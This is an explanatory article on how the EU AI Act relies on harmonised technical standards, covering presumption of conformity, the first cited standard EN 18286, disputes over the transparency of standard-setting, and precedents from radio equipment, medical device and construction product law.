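# How AI regulation works when technical standards lag behind legal duties

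## What does it mean for a standard to stand in for a law?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. It is designed as a product safety law, like those the EU already applies to toys and lifts. Legislators specified the results a product must achieve and left the technical detail to standards. These are voluntary specifications that experts from industry, academia and civil society negotiate in standards organisations. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

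With AI, the law came well before the standards. The duties for systems the Act treats as high-risk were originally to start in August 2026. By October, the standards bodies had published one of the standards those duties rely on, and legislators had already postponed the duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, shows why the missing documents matter. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Suppose a provider sells software that sorts job applications, a use on the Act's high-risk list, and 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so its accuracy, measured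 as the share of correct decisions, is 90%. A second program finds 80 of the 100 suitable applicants and wrongly lets through 150 of the others. It is right about 830 people, so its accuracy is lower, at 83%, even though the first program is useless because it finds no suitable applicants.

The provider could instead measure the share of suitable applicants that the program finds, which is 0% for the first program and 80% for the second. It could also measure the share of the program's selections that are suitable (80 of 230, or about 35%, for the second program), or compare the error rates for men and women. For any of these measures, someone must first decide which applicants were actually suitable. Article 15 doesn't specify which measure to use, how to decide who is suitable, or what score is good enough.

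The rest of the legal text helps a little. *Recital 74*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider whose system does far worse than its competitors' therefore risks falling short, but an average provider still has no number to aim for. Under Article 15, the European Commission, the EU's executive, is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Meanwhile, the provider must choose metrics and declare them with its accuracy levels in the instructions for use, before it knows whether an authority will consider those levels good enough.

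*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that the accuracy standard should include criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, and methods for measuring and reporting the results reliably. It also warns that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Even with a finished standard, the seller of recruitment software might therefore have to follow the standard's procedure to choose and defend its own accuracy threshold.

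### Why EU law relies on standards at all

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote the technical detail themselves. The European Commission's handbook on product law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), calls this the Old Approach and says the detail was there because national authorities lacked confidence in companies on matters of health and safety. Until 1986, every such text also needed the unanimous agreement of the member states. Hansard (1985) records the British minister Paul Channon telling Parliament in March 1985 that the work had "proved disappointingly slow".

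In 1979, the Court of Justice limited the grounds on which one member state could keep out another's products, in a dispute over a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained too little alcohol for German rules. According to the Commission's handbook, if a country may bar a product only for failing an essential requirement, European law needs to include only essential requirements.

The Council of the European Communities, made up of national ministers, adopted that idea as the New Approach in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985). Under the resolution, legislation sets only essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical means open. Standards organisations write the technical specifications. These are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the essential requirements. A producer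 may use another method but must then prove that the product complies.

The ministers wanted to stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product" and to legislate for wide product groups and types of risk instead, and they succeeded. According to the Commission's handbook, about 27 directives have New Approach elements, against some 700 traditional ones for industrial products, and those 27 opened entire industrial sectors to free trade. The split also made technical detail easier to update, because a standards committee could revise a test method when the technology changed, whereas amending an essential requirement took a new directive.

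The New Legislative Framework of 2008 kept this division of labour and clarified the rules around it. It consists mainly of two acts that the EU adopted on the same day. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes one as a set of model provisions for use in each product law, including the rules on who may assess products and how, and the other as covering accreditation, the public control of those assessors. The second act also consolidated the meaning of the CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to declare that its product meets EU requirements. The AI Act follows the 2008 template and keeps most of its vocabulary.

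### The vocabulary, with a teddy bear

The EU's 2009 directive on toy safety requires that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, be too big to swallow or inhale. This is an essential requirement. It doesn't specify a test, so the European standard EN 71-1 provides one. For a teddy bear with plastic eyes, a tester pulls at an eye with a set force and, if it comes off, places it in a small cylinder that approximates a young child's throat. If the eye fits entirely inside, the bear fails.

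EN 71-1 is a harmonised standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines the term as a European standard that a standards organisation adopts for applying EU product legislation, after a formal request from the Commission called a standardisation request. A finished standard gains its legal effect only when the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

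Citing a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to disprove conformity.

Before the bear goes on sale, its maker must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the product meets the law. The procedures range from the manufacturer's own production checks to an examination of the design and the whole quality system by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. For toys, the choice of procedure depends partly on the standards. A maker that has followed cited standards covering all the relevant requirements can do the assessment itself.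 Otherwise, a notified body must examine a sample. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the bear.

Public authorities generally do not approve toys before they are sold. They check products already on the market, and the 1985 resolution gave them the power to withdraw a dangerous toy even when its documents met the requirements. The resolution expressly allowed for the possibility that the standard itself was at fault.

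A standard stands in for a law in a fairly narrow sense. The legislation still sets the legal duty, and nobody has to use the standard. A company that does use it gains a favourable starting position in any dispute and, for some products, a cheaper route to market.

The ministers of 1985 also considered what would happen without a standard. Their resolution called for essential requirements precise enough to create enforceable obligations and to let certification bodies certify products "straight away" without standards. The rule on toy parts passes that test fairly easily, because an assessor who had never heard of EN 71-1 could still check whether a plastic eye would fit in a two-year-old's throat. Article 15 passes it much less well, because an assessor would have to choose a metric, a test set and a threshold before examining anything, and a second assessor could reasonably choose different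 ones.

AI may not suit this method of lawmaking at all. According to the Commission's handbook, the New Approach works only where products are similar enough to share common requirements and their hazards are suited to standardisation. Recruitment software and the safety component of an industrial machine have little in common besides being AI. However, the Joint Research Centre noted that committees were already drafting accuracy standards for particular types of system, such as computer vision and language processing. If AI divides well into such types, the objection is much weaker, though committees would have many more standards to write.

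### The two parts of the AI Act

The high-risk part of the Act is the one that copies product safety law most closely. A high-risk AI system gets its status in one of two ways: it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I of the Act), or it serves a use that legislators listed as risky, such as recruitment (Annex III). Article 8 obliges these systems to meet the requirements that follow:

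- Article 9: a system for managing risks
- Article 10: the quality and governance of data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: automatic record-keeping
- Article 13: information for the organisations that use the system
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 17 also requires the provider itself to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping its products compliant. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, for standards in ten areas that largely match this list. The postponed duties now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

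The other part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them; Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. Under Article 53, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

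These duties have applied since August 2025. Cited standards would give model providers a presumption of conformity too, but the Commission had not yet requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry that presumption.

Whether Article 55 applies depends first on training compute, the total number of calculations used to adjust a model's internal values as it learns. These calculations are mostly multiplications and additions, and they are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures speed. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations every second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while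 ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

### Two kinds of missing standard

The seller of recruitment software and the developer of a large model lack different kinds of standards. The seller knows that Article 15 will apply to its product, because recruitment is on the list, but it doesn't know how to satisfy the article. It needs a compliance standard, a document that describes how to meet a duty. Until one exists, the duty still applies in full, but the seller has no presumption to rely on and must make its own case that its metric and score are appropriate.

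The developer must first determine whether the duty applies to it. Suppose its main training run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it used another 2 × 10^24 to generate artificial text for the model to learn from. The model falls below the threshold if only the main run counts, but exceeds it if both count, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The developer needs a measurement standard, a document that fixes how to determine the quantity on which a duty depends. Without one, two careful companies could train identical models, count differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether Article 55 applies to them. A presumption of conformity doesn't help here, because it only makes it easier for a company to prove that it has met a duty that already applies.

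The word "measurement" can mislead, because Article 15 also calls for measurement methods, and those belong with compliance standards. They would show how accurate a system is, but the provider owes an appropriate level of accuracy whatever the result. The test is whether the result determines if the duty exists. The age limit in toy law is a rough counterpart, because the maker of the bear has to establish that it is for children under three before the rule on small parts matters. But a shop assistant could usually tell that by looking at the bear, while nobody can tell how many FLOP a training run used by looking at the finished model.

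A developer whose model is above the threshold also faces the first kind of gap. Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools", but the Commission has not yet asked anyone to write the standards.

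## How does a privately written standard gain legal effect?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Their standards gain legal effect when the Commission cites them. The Commission cited the AI Act's first standard almost a year after the draft opened for public comment. Regulation 1025/2012 governs the Commission's part in the procedure, and the standards bodies' internal rules govern the rest.

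### From request to citation

The Commission first drafts a standardisation request. It consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups, and a committee of member states votes on the text. The standards bodies then have a month to accept or refuse. For the AI Act, the Commission made a first request in 2023, before legislators had adopted the law, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and explain how they have involved small firms and civil society.

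JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work by consensus. Commission officials may attend as observers. Seven had registered by early 2026, five of them from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises the Act's implementation. The observers explain the law to the experts and warn them of problems that would prevent citation, but they have no vote and write none of the text.

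Once the committee has finished a draft, the national standards bodies put it out to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national body, and the committee revises the text in response. The national bodies then hold a formal vote. Once voting starts, only the annexes that link the standard to legislation can change, according to CEN-CENELEC's (2021) answers about electromagnetic compatibility standards. If the vote succeeds, the organisations ratify the standard, and the national bodies publish and sell it.

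At this point the standard still has no effect under the AI Act. The Commission must first assess whether it satisfies the request and covers the intended legal requirements. The Commission can hire outside consultants for this, but for AI it has chosen to use its own staff in the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it through an implementing decision.

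The Commission has already used this power of judgement at least once, when it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, could serve as the standard for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. It concluded that the two differ too much on what "risk" means and on what a management system is for.

A standard can also lose its legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements the standard aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction removes the presumption of conformity from part of the standard. In 2015, for instance, the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machinery but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see from the cab. Manufacturers could still build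 cabs to that clause, but they had to show separately that the driver's view was safe.

### What citation changes

Suppose a seller of recruitment software sets up its quality procedures exactly as a standard describes. The experts' agreement on those procedures is only evidence in the seller's favour until the standard is cited, when the burden of proof passes to the authority.

An authority can rebut the presumption in two ways. It may find that the seller did not follow the standard, perhaps because half the test records are missing. Or it may argue that the system falls short of the Act even though the seller followed every clause, in which case the standard itself is at fault. Under Article 79, an authority that restricts a system for non-compliance must tell the Commission and the other member states whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard was the cause. If it was, and the Commission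 considers the restriction justified, Article 81 requires the Commission to start the objection procedure against the standard.

Article 82 allows an authority to demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. A provider that has fully documented its compliance with the cited standards may therefore still have to change or withdraw its product.

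### How much of the law a standard covers

Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", and the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats this limit. Annex ZA, at the back of a standard, shows how far its coverage extends. It is a table that lists provisions of the law in the first column, the matching clauses of the standard in the second, and remarks, such as a condition or a gap, in the third.

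The table in Annex ZA shows which legal provisions a standard covers, so a lawyer would probably read it first, even though the annex is labelled "informative", which normally means that the user can skip it. If a provision has no row in the table, following the standard's other clauses does not create a presumption of conformity with that provision. The European Commission noted in its 2025 request that the presumption also extends to systems that conform to "parts" of a cited standard. A company that adopts only the clauses on testing can therefore rely on the presumption for the matching row, but must itself show that it meets the other requirements.

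The standards body drafts this table and the Commission checks it. The formal vote freezes the clauses, but the annex can still change afterward, so narrowing the table is probably the easiest late fix. If the Commission finds that a clause does too little to meet a provision, the standards body can remove that row without reopening the text. The provider then has one more requirement to meet without the standard's help.

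### The first cited standard

The first standard to complete the procedure for the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and ran until January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard the same month, so companies could use it for three months before the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Some summaries mistakenly give October as the publication date. The Commission announced the citation five days after making it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

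During those three months, the standard had no legal effect under the Act, although its wording was the same as it is now. This made little practical difference, because legislators had already postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. If the duties had started in August 2026 as first planned, a provider that followed the new standard would have gone more than two months without a presumption of conformity.

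Annex ZA suggests that EN 18286 has a more modest effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claimed when the standard was published ("This standard changes everything"). The rows below come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft, with the legal duties put in plain words.

| Provision of the AI Act | What the provider must do | Clauses in the draft | Limits on coverage |
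|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | 8.7.1 | The rest of Article 11(1), including what the documentation must contain, has no row |
| Article 17(1)(a) | Have a strategy for complying with the Act | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(d) | Have procedures for examining, testing and validating the system | 8.4 | None stated |
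| Article 17(1)(f) | Have procedures for managing data | 8.5 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Include a risk management system | 8.1 | Only if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(h) | Set up monitoring of the system after sale | 9.4 | None stated |
| Article 17(2) | Apply the quality system in proportion to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

The remaining rows deal with the other points of Article 17(1), such as keeping records and reporting serious incidents. The draft also had a row for Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty in full, but the final table does not. The published standard covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence is the only part it covers of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the high-risk system itself.

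The seller of recruitment software now has a cited standard that describes how to organise its testing. The seller needs written procedures, responsible staff, records and a way to correct mistakes. If it has all of these, an authority must presume that its testing procedures satisfy Article 17. But the authority can still question whether finding 80 of 100 suitable applicants is accurate enough, because Article 15 covers accuracy. The draft refers to a separate standard, prEN 18229-2, for methods of testing accuracy.

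The row on risk management has a similar gap. A provider that fully follows clause 8.1 benefits from the presumption only if its risk management system also complies with Article 9. Another draft standard, prEN 18228, is meant to show how to comply with that article. Until the Commission cites that standard, the provider must itself show that it complies with Article 9 before it can rely on the presumption for this row.

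A quality management standard also fits the Commission's checklist rather awkwardly. Under the checklist, which was evidently written with products in mind, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". It could hardly avoid them, because Article 17 itself regulates how the provider runs its business, including its management of resources.

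### When a private text becomes part of EU law

A dispute over cracked floors in Dublin clarified the legal status of cited standards. The builder James Elliott Construction had used crushed stone from a supplier, Irish Asphalt, in a youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The companies' contract referred to a national standard based on a European one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

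In its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though private experts wrote it. The Court reasoned mainly that publication gives the standard legal effects and that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the drafting within limits set by the essential requirements.

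The same judgment also limited the presumption's effect. An Irish court did not have to find the stone fit for use under the law on sale of goods just because it complied with the European standard. The presumption helps a product move freely around the EU market, but a dissatisfied customer can still sue under national contract law. By the same logic, a recruitment firm that buys useless software could probably still sue the seller, whatever standards the seller had followed.

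The second case concerned free access to standards, which standards bodies copyright and sell to fund part of their work. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024, the Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Public.Resource.Org*. It held that people must be able to know the law that applies to them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

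The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286 became one of these in October 2026. But the Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes, agendas or experts' contributions, because they have no legal effects. It also argues that it must refuse to disclose them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

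On a narrow reading of the ruling, the Commission has a good case, since an uncited draft binds nobody. However, under its position the public has a right to read a standard only after the content has been settled. The public enquiry reduces this problem considerably. Anyone could comment on EN 18286 through the national bodies, and the full draft was available on a website of the Greek standards body. But outsiders could not see who had argued for which clause before the draft appeared.

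### The complaint about industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, has pressed the European Commission on this point since late 2024. It complained that the committee writing what would become EU law had no public minutes and no list of participants. The Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of every meeting. Under the same code, participants should not reveal who said what, or whom that person works for, outside the official minutes without consent.

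The group then asked the Commission, under the EU's law on access to documents, for the minutes of one JTC 21 working group and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold them. Several of its officials can log in to the committee's folders on the standards bodies' online platform, but the Commission regards the documents there as belonging to CEN and CENELEC. The platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Someone who works for a large technology company, or for a consultancy that has one as a client, would appear only as an expert from a national body.

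Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the standards committee's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The committee would then follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

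The Commission disputed the claim of dominance, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is limited evidence. The Commission holds no official statistics on the committee's membership, and the questionnaire results are on the standards bodies' online platform. The "independent" category is also broad and could include consultants, who are common in the field. Nor does a headcount measure influence, because an expert whose employer pays for months of meetings can shape a text more than one who attends when funding allows.

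As a partial counterweight, the EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, but this money covers every field of standardisation, from machinery to AI. In JTC 21, the environmental organisation seems mostly to watch, while the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that developed the quality management standard, the only standard that has legal effect under the Act. Big technology companies therefore did not chair that group, but this does not show who wrote the standard's clauses.

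The Commission also defended industry's involvement, arguing that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that private companies will be the main users of the results. It rejected the proposed rules on conflicts of interest because they would exclude experts who work for AI providers. This is a fair objection to banning conflicted experts, but a much weaker one to publishing their names and employers, which would exclude nobody. On publication, the Commission argued only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

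The European Ombudsman (Anjinho, 2025) opened an inquiry in September 2025 and decided to inspect Commission documents as well as put questions. One question, about the reasoning in *James Elliott Construction*, was how the Commission could disclaim responsibility for the process and its results if the Court treats standards as EU law partly because the Commission monitors the work. The Commission answered that it monitors closely and decides whether to cite a standard, but has no power to interfere in the technical content. The Ombudsman thanked the Commission for a detailed response in February 2026 and its constructive engagement (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

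Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026) lists the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised her request for more openness in the development of AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore failed to establish that the Commission had broken the rules of good administration, but it gained the Ombudsman's support for greater transparency. The Commission can decline the request because an Ombudsman cannot give it binding orders.

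### Choices about rights

Some of the questions that AI standards raise concern people's rights. Critics argue that a private committee should not answer these questions, even if it publishes every participant's name and all its minutes.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. A program that selects exactly those 100 people makes no errors about either sex, but it selects 12% of the men and only 8% of the women. A standard that measured bias by comparing error rates would pass this program, while one that compared selection rates would flag it. The better measure depends partly on who decided which applicants were suitable. If managers with a low opinion of women made that decision, the program got its perfect score by reproducing their prejudice.

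JTC 21 is preparing a standard on managing bias, and choosing between bias measures is partly a decision about what equal treatment means. A committee could present that choice as a technical detail, and many readers would probably never notice. In a smaller example, Annex A of the draft EN 18286 advises providers to consult people whose rights a system could affect, starting before design and development. But the annex is informative and uses "should", while the presumption of conformity depends only on the normative clauses, which contain the requirements that anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. A provider could therefore skip the consultation without losing the presumption for that reason.

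The legal form of this objection goes back to *Meroni* (1958), in which the Court of Justice allowed a predecessor of the Commission to give private bodies clearly defined executive tasks under supervision, but not wide discretion. A paper that Corporate Europe Observatory commissioned from an outside lawyer makes the related argument that standard-setting must respect the rule of law as the EU's Treaty and its Charter of Fundamental Rights protect it, including the public's right to take part. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends a special check on new product laws to ensure that they don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

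Defenders of the system can reply that nobody has delegated any lawmaking. Legislators set the essential requirements, the Commission decides whether to cite a standard, and Parliament and the member states can object. Companies can also use another method. The Court's reasoning in *James Elliott Construction* supports this view, because the Court described the standard as an implementing measure strictly governed by the essential requirements.

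The legal requirement behind the standard for small toy parts is specific, but Article 15 of the AI Act asks for an "appropriate level of accuracy", which sets few strict limits on what a standard can contain. The vaguer the legal requirement, the more the standards committee decides for itself, and the harder it is for the Commission to say that a particular choice was wrong. Vague law also makes the freedom to use another method less useful, because a company that departs from the standard has little else to prove that it complies.

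In its checklist, the Commission tells committees not to interpret legal requirements, to prevent them from making law. But choosing a bias measure means deciding what equal treatment requires, so the instruction only changes who decides. Private experts decide if the standard selects a measure; otherwise each provider decides for its own product, with even less scrutiny than the committee would have had. The committee seems preferable, because its draft at least goes through a public enquiry and a vote.

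BEUC wants legislators to make more of these decisions themselves by writing requirements precise enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. This answers the objection most directly, but if legislators wrote a measure of bias into the Act, they would have to amend the Act each time researchers found a better one.

The Commission proposed a reform of the standardisation system in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the reform would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. The small-business association SMEunited warned, in a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. A faster committee with more small firms would still have to choose how to measure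 bias, unless the law or the Commission's request already specified the method.

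## What has product safety law done when standards were missing?

Before the AI Act, standards also lagged behind legal duties in EU laws on connected radio equipment, medical devices and construction products. The same could happen in December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, begin to apply.

### Radio equipment: a later deadline and a partial citation

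The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers devices that communicate by radio, from phones to baby monitors. Three of its essential requirements concern cybersecurity: a device must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must guard against fraud. These requirements had no effect until the Commission specified which devices they covered. It did so in October 2021 with Delegated Regulation 2022/30, which gave manufacturers until 1 August 2024 to comply. The Commission adopts delegated regulations itself, under powers granted by legislators, so it could change the date without a new law from Parliament and the member states.

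The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022, nine months after adopting the duty, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. The two bodies had never written standards on these subjects for such products, and they asked for at least nine more months. That would have left about a month before the duty applied for the Commission to assess and cite the standards and for manufacturers to apply them. In July 2023 the Commission postponed the duty to 1 August 2025, as legislators later did on a larger scale with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) explains that standards are voluntary but that their absence makes compliance "very cumbersome".

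The extra year was only just enough. According to the testing company Nemko, the three standards (the EN 18031 series) came out in August 2024, the month the duty was originally due to start. The Commission cited them on 30 January 2025, which gave manufacturers six months to use them before the duty began. Without the delay, manufacturers would have been under the duty for the six months before citation, with no presumption of conformity.

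The Commission also found faults in the standards. It cited them with restrictions, as it had done with the standard for earth-moving machinery, instead of sending them back. The table below lists the exclusions in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) and their consequences, which the Commission explained in separate guidance.

| What the Commission excluded | Standards affected | The Commission's reason | Can manufacturers still assess their own products? |
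|---|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | All three | They contain explanations and examples, not specifications | Yes |
| The option of letting users go without a password | All three | It leaves the risk of unauthorised access | Yes, if they don't use the option |
| Access controls that shut out parents or guardians | EN 18031-2, for toys and childcare devices among others | Some permitted types of control may not work with parental control | Yes, if parents or guardians have control |
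| The criteria for secure updates | EN 18031-3, for devices that handle money | None of the listed methods is enough by itself | No |

The last column matters because, as with toys, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014) lets manufacturers assess their own products against the cybersecurity requirements only if they have fully applied cited standards.

A manufacturer that fully follows EN 18031-1 still has no presumption of conformity for a home security camera if the owner can skip the password screen. Making the password compulsory restores the presumption, and with it the manufacturer's right to self-assess the camera.

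The maker of a payment terminal has no such remedy. The standard lists digital signatures, secure communication and access control as ways of protecting updates, along with a category for other methods. Combining the first three would probably be safer than anything the standard requires, but the maker would still need a notified body, because the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* rules out the presumption of conformity "regardless of the design of the product". When the Commission issued this guidance, 24 notified bodies in the EU were competent to do the work.

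Some manufacturers paid for an outside assessment that the law did not require. Nemko, which sells such assessments and so has an interest in saying this, reported that many used a third party because they were unsure how to interpret the standards. The choice makes sense, because a certificate removes the risk that a company misreads a restriction and assesses its own product when it had no right to.

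Because of the gap, users bought devices for another year without the new protections, and makers of payment devices had to pay for assessments and wait for them. Neither the postponement nor the citation decision includes an estimate of these effects. Citing the series with restrictions still burdened manufacturers less than refusing to cite it, because a refusal would have meant that every manufacturer of covered equipment needed one of those 24 bodies.

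### Medical devices: the duty without the standards

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 replaced older directives with stricter rules. Legislators postponed its start by a year because of the pandemic, and it began to apply on 26 May 2021, before the Commission had cited any standards for it. CEN and CENELEC had refused the Commission's first standardisation request in 2020, and the Commission adopted a second only in April 2021, six weeks before the start date. In July 2021 it cited the first five standards, all about sterilisation or the biological safety of materials. It did not cite the general standard on risk management, which nearly every manufacturer uses, until May 2022.

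For that first year, manufacturers relied mainly on standards that had no legal effect under the new law. The regulation requires devices to be safe in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a recognised standard is good evidence of that. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, endorsed this approach in April 2021, advising that the latest edition of a standard should count as reflecting the state of the art whether or not the Commission has cited it.

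A company that made software for heart monitors could therefore keep using EN 62304, the established standard for medical software development, which the Commission had cited under the old directives. Following it did not give the company a presumption of conformity under the new regulation, so a notified body could ask for further proof. But assessors had worked with the standard for years, and both they and the manufacturers knew what a good file looked like. Although the legal burden of proof had shifted to the manufacturer, the evidence it had to produce probably changed much less.

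The Commission also filled a few gaps itself with common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts without a standards body. Under this regulation, manufacturers must follow them unless they can justify an equivalent solution. One set covers products such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers, which have no medical purpose but carry risks similar to those of medical devices. Legislators had delayed the regulation for these products until their common specifications applied. The Commission adopted the specifications in December 2022, and they applied from June 2023.

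The worst bottleneck was the notified bodies. Manufacturers of radio equipment can avoid an outside assessment by using a cited standard. For medical devices, the need for an outside assessment depends on the device's risk, so even a complete set of cited standards would have spared hardly any manufacturers. The regulation moved many devices into higher risk classes and required every notified body to qualify again under tougher rules. According to the Commission's proposal of January 2023, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. About 17,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

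Parliament and the member states responded in March 2023 with Regulation 2023/607, which aimed to prevent shortages in hospitals. It let devices with old certificates stay on the market until the end of 2027 for the riskiest types and the end of 2028 for most others, if the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

Manufacturers had to produce extra evidence and wait in long queues. Patients risked losing devices they needed, and after the extension they still received some devices that nobody had yet assessed under the stricter rules. The missing standards can explain only part of this. They left assessors and manufacturers with more to argue about in each file, but there would have been too few assessors even if the standards had existed.

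### Construction products: standards without citation

In construction, the standards bodies kept writing standards, but the Commission largely stopped citing them. The Construction Products Regulation of 2011 gives standards a different role from the one they have in most product law. A construction standard sets out how to measure and declare a product's performance, such as how well a panel insulates, while national building rules set how much insulation a house needs. Once the Commission has cited a standard and a transition period has passed, manufacturers must use it.

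After the *James Elliott* ruling of 2016 confirmed that cited standards are part of EU law, the Commission examined construction standards more strictly and accepted few of them. A committee might finish a new edition with a better test, but the old edition kept its legal force. A manufacturer of insulation panels then had to declare performance under the old test, and to test again if its customers wanted results from the new one.

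Other sectors' workarounds for missing standards were little help here. A manufacturer could not argue that the newer edition was the state of the art, because the law required the cited method. It could ask an approved body for a European Technical Assessment, an individual evaluation for products that no standard fully covered. This suited novel products better than ordinary ones whose standard had gone out of date.

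The European Parliament and Council changed this with a new law, the *Regulation laying down harmonised rules for the marketing of construction products* (2024). If the standards bodies do not deliver acceptable standards, the Commission can now set the technical rules itself. In the third recital, the Parliament and Council acknowledged that the old framework had underperformed, including in the development of standards, and referred to a 2019 Commission evaluation.

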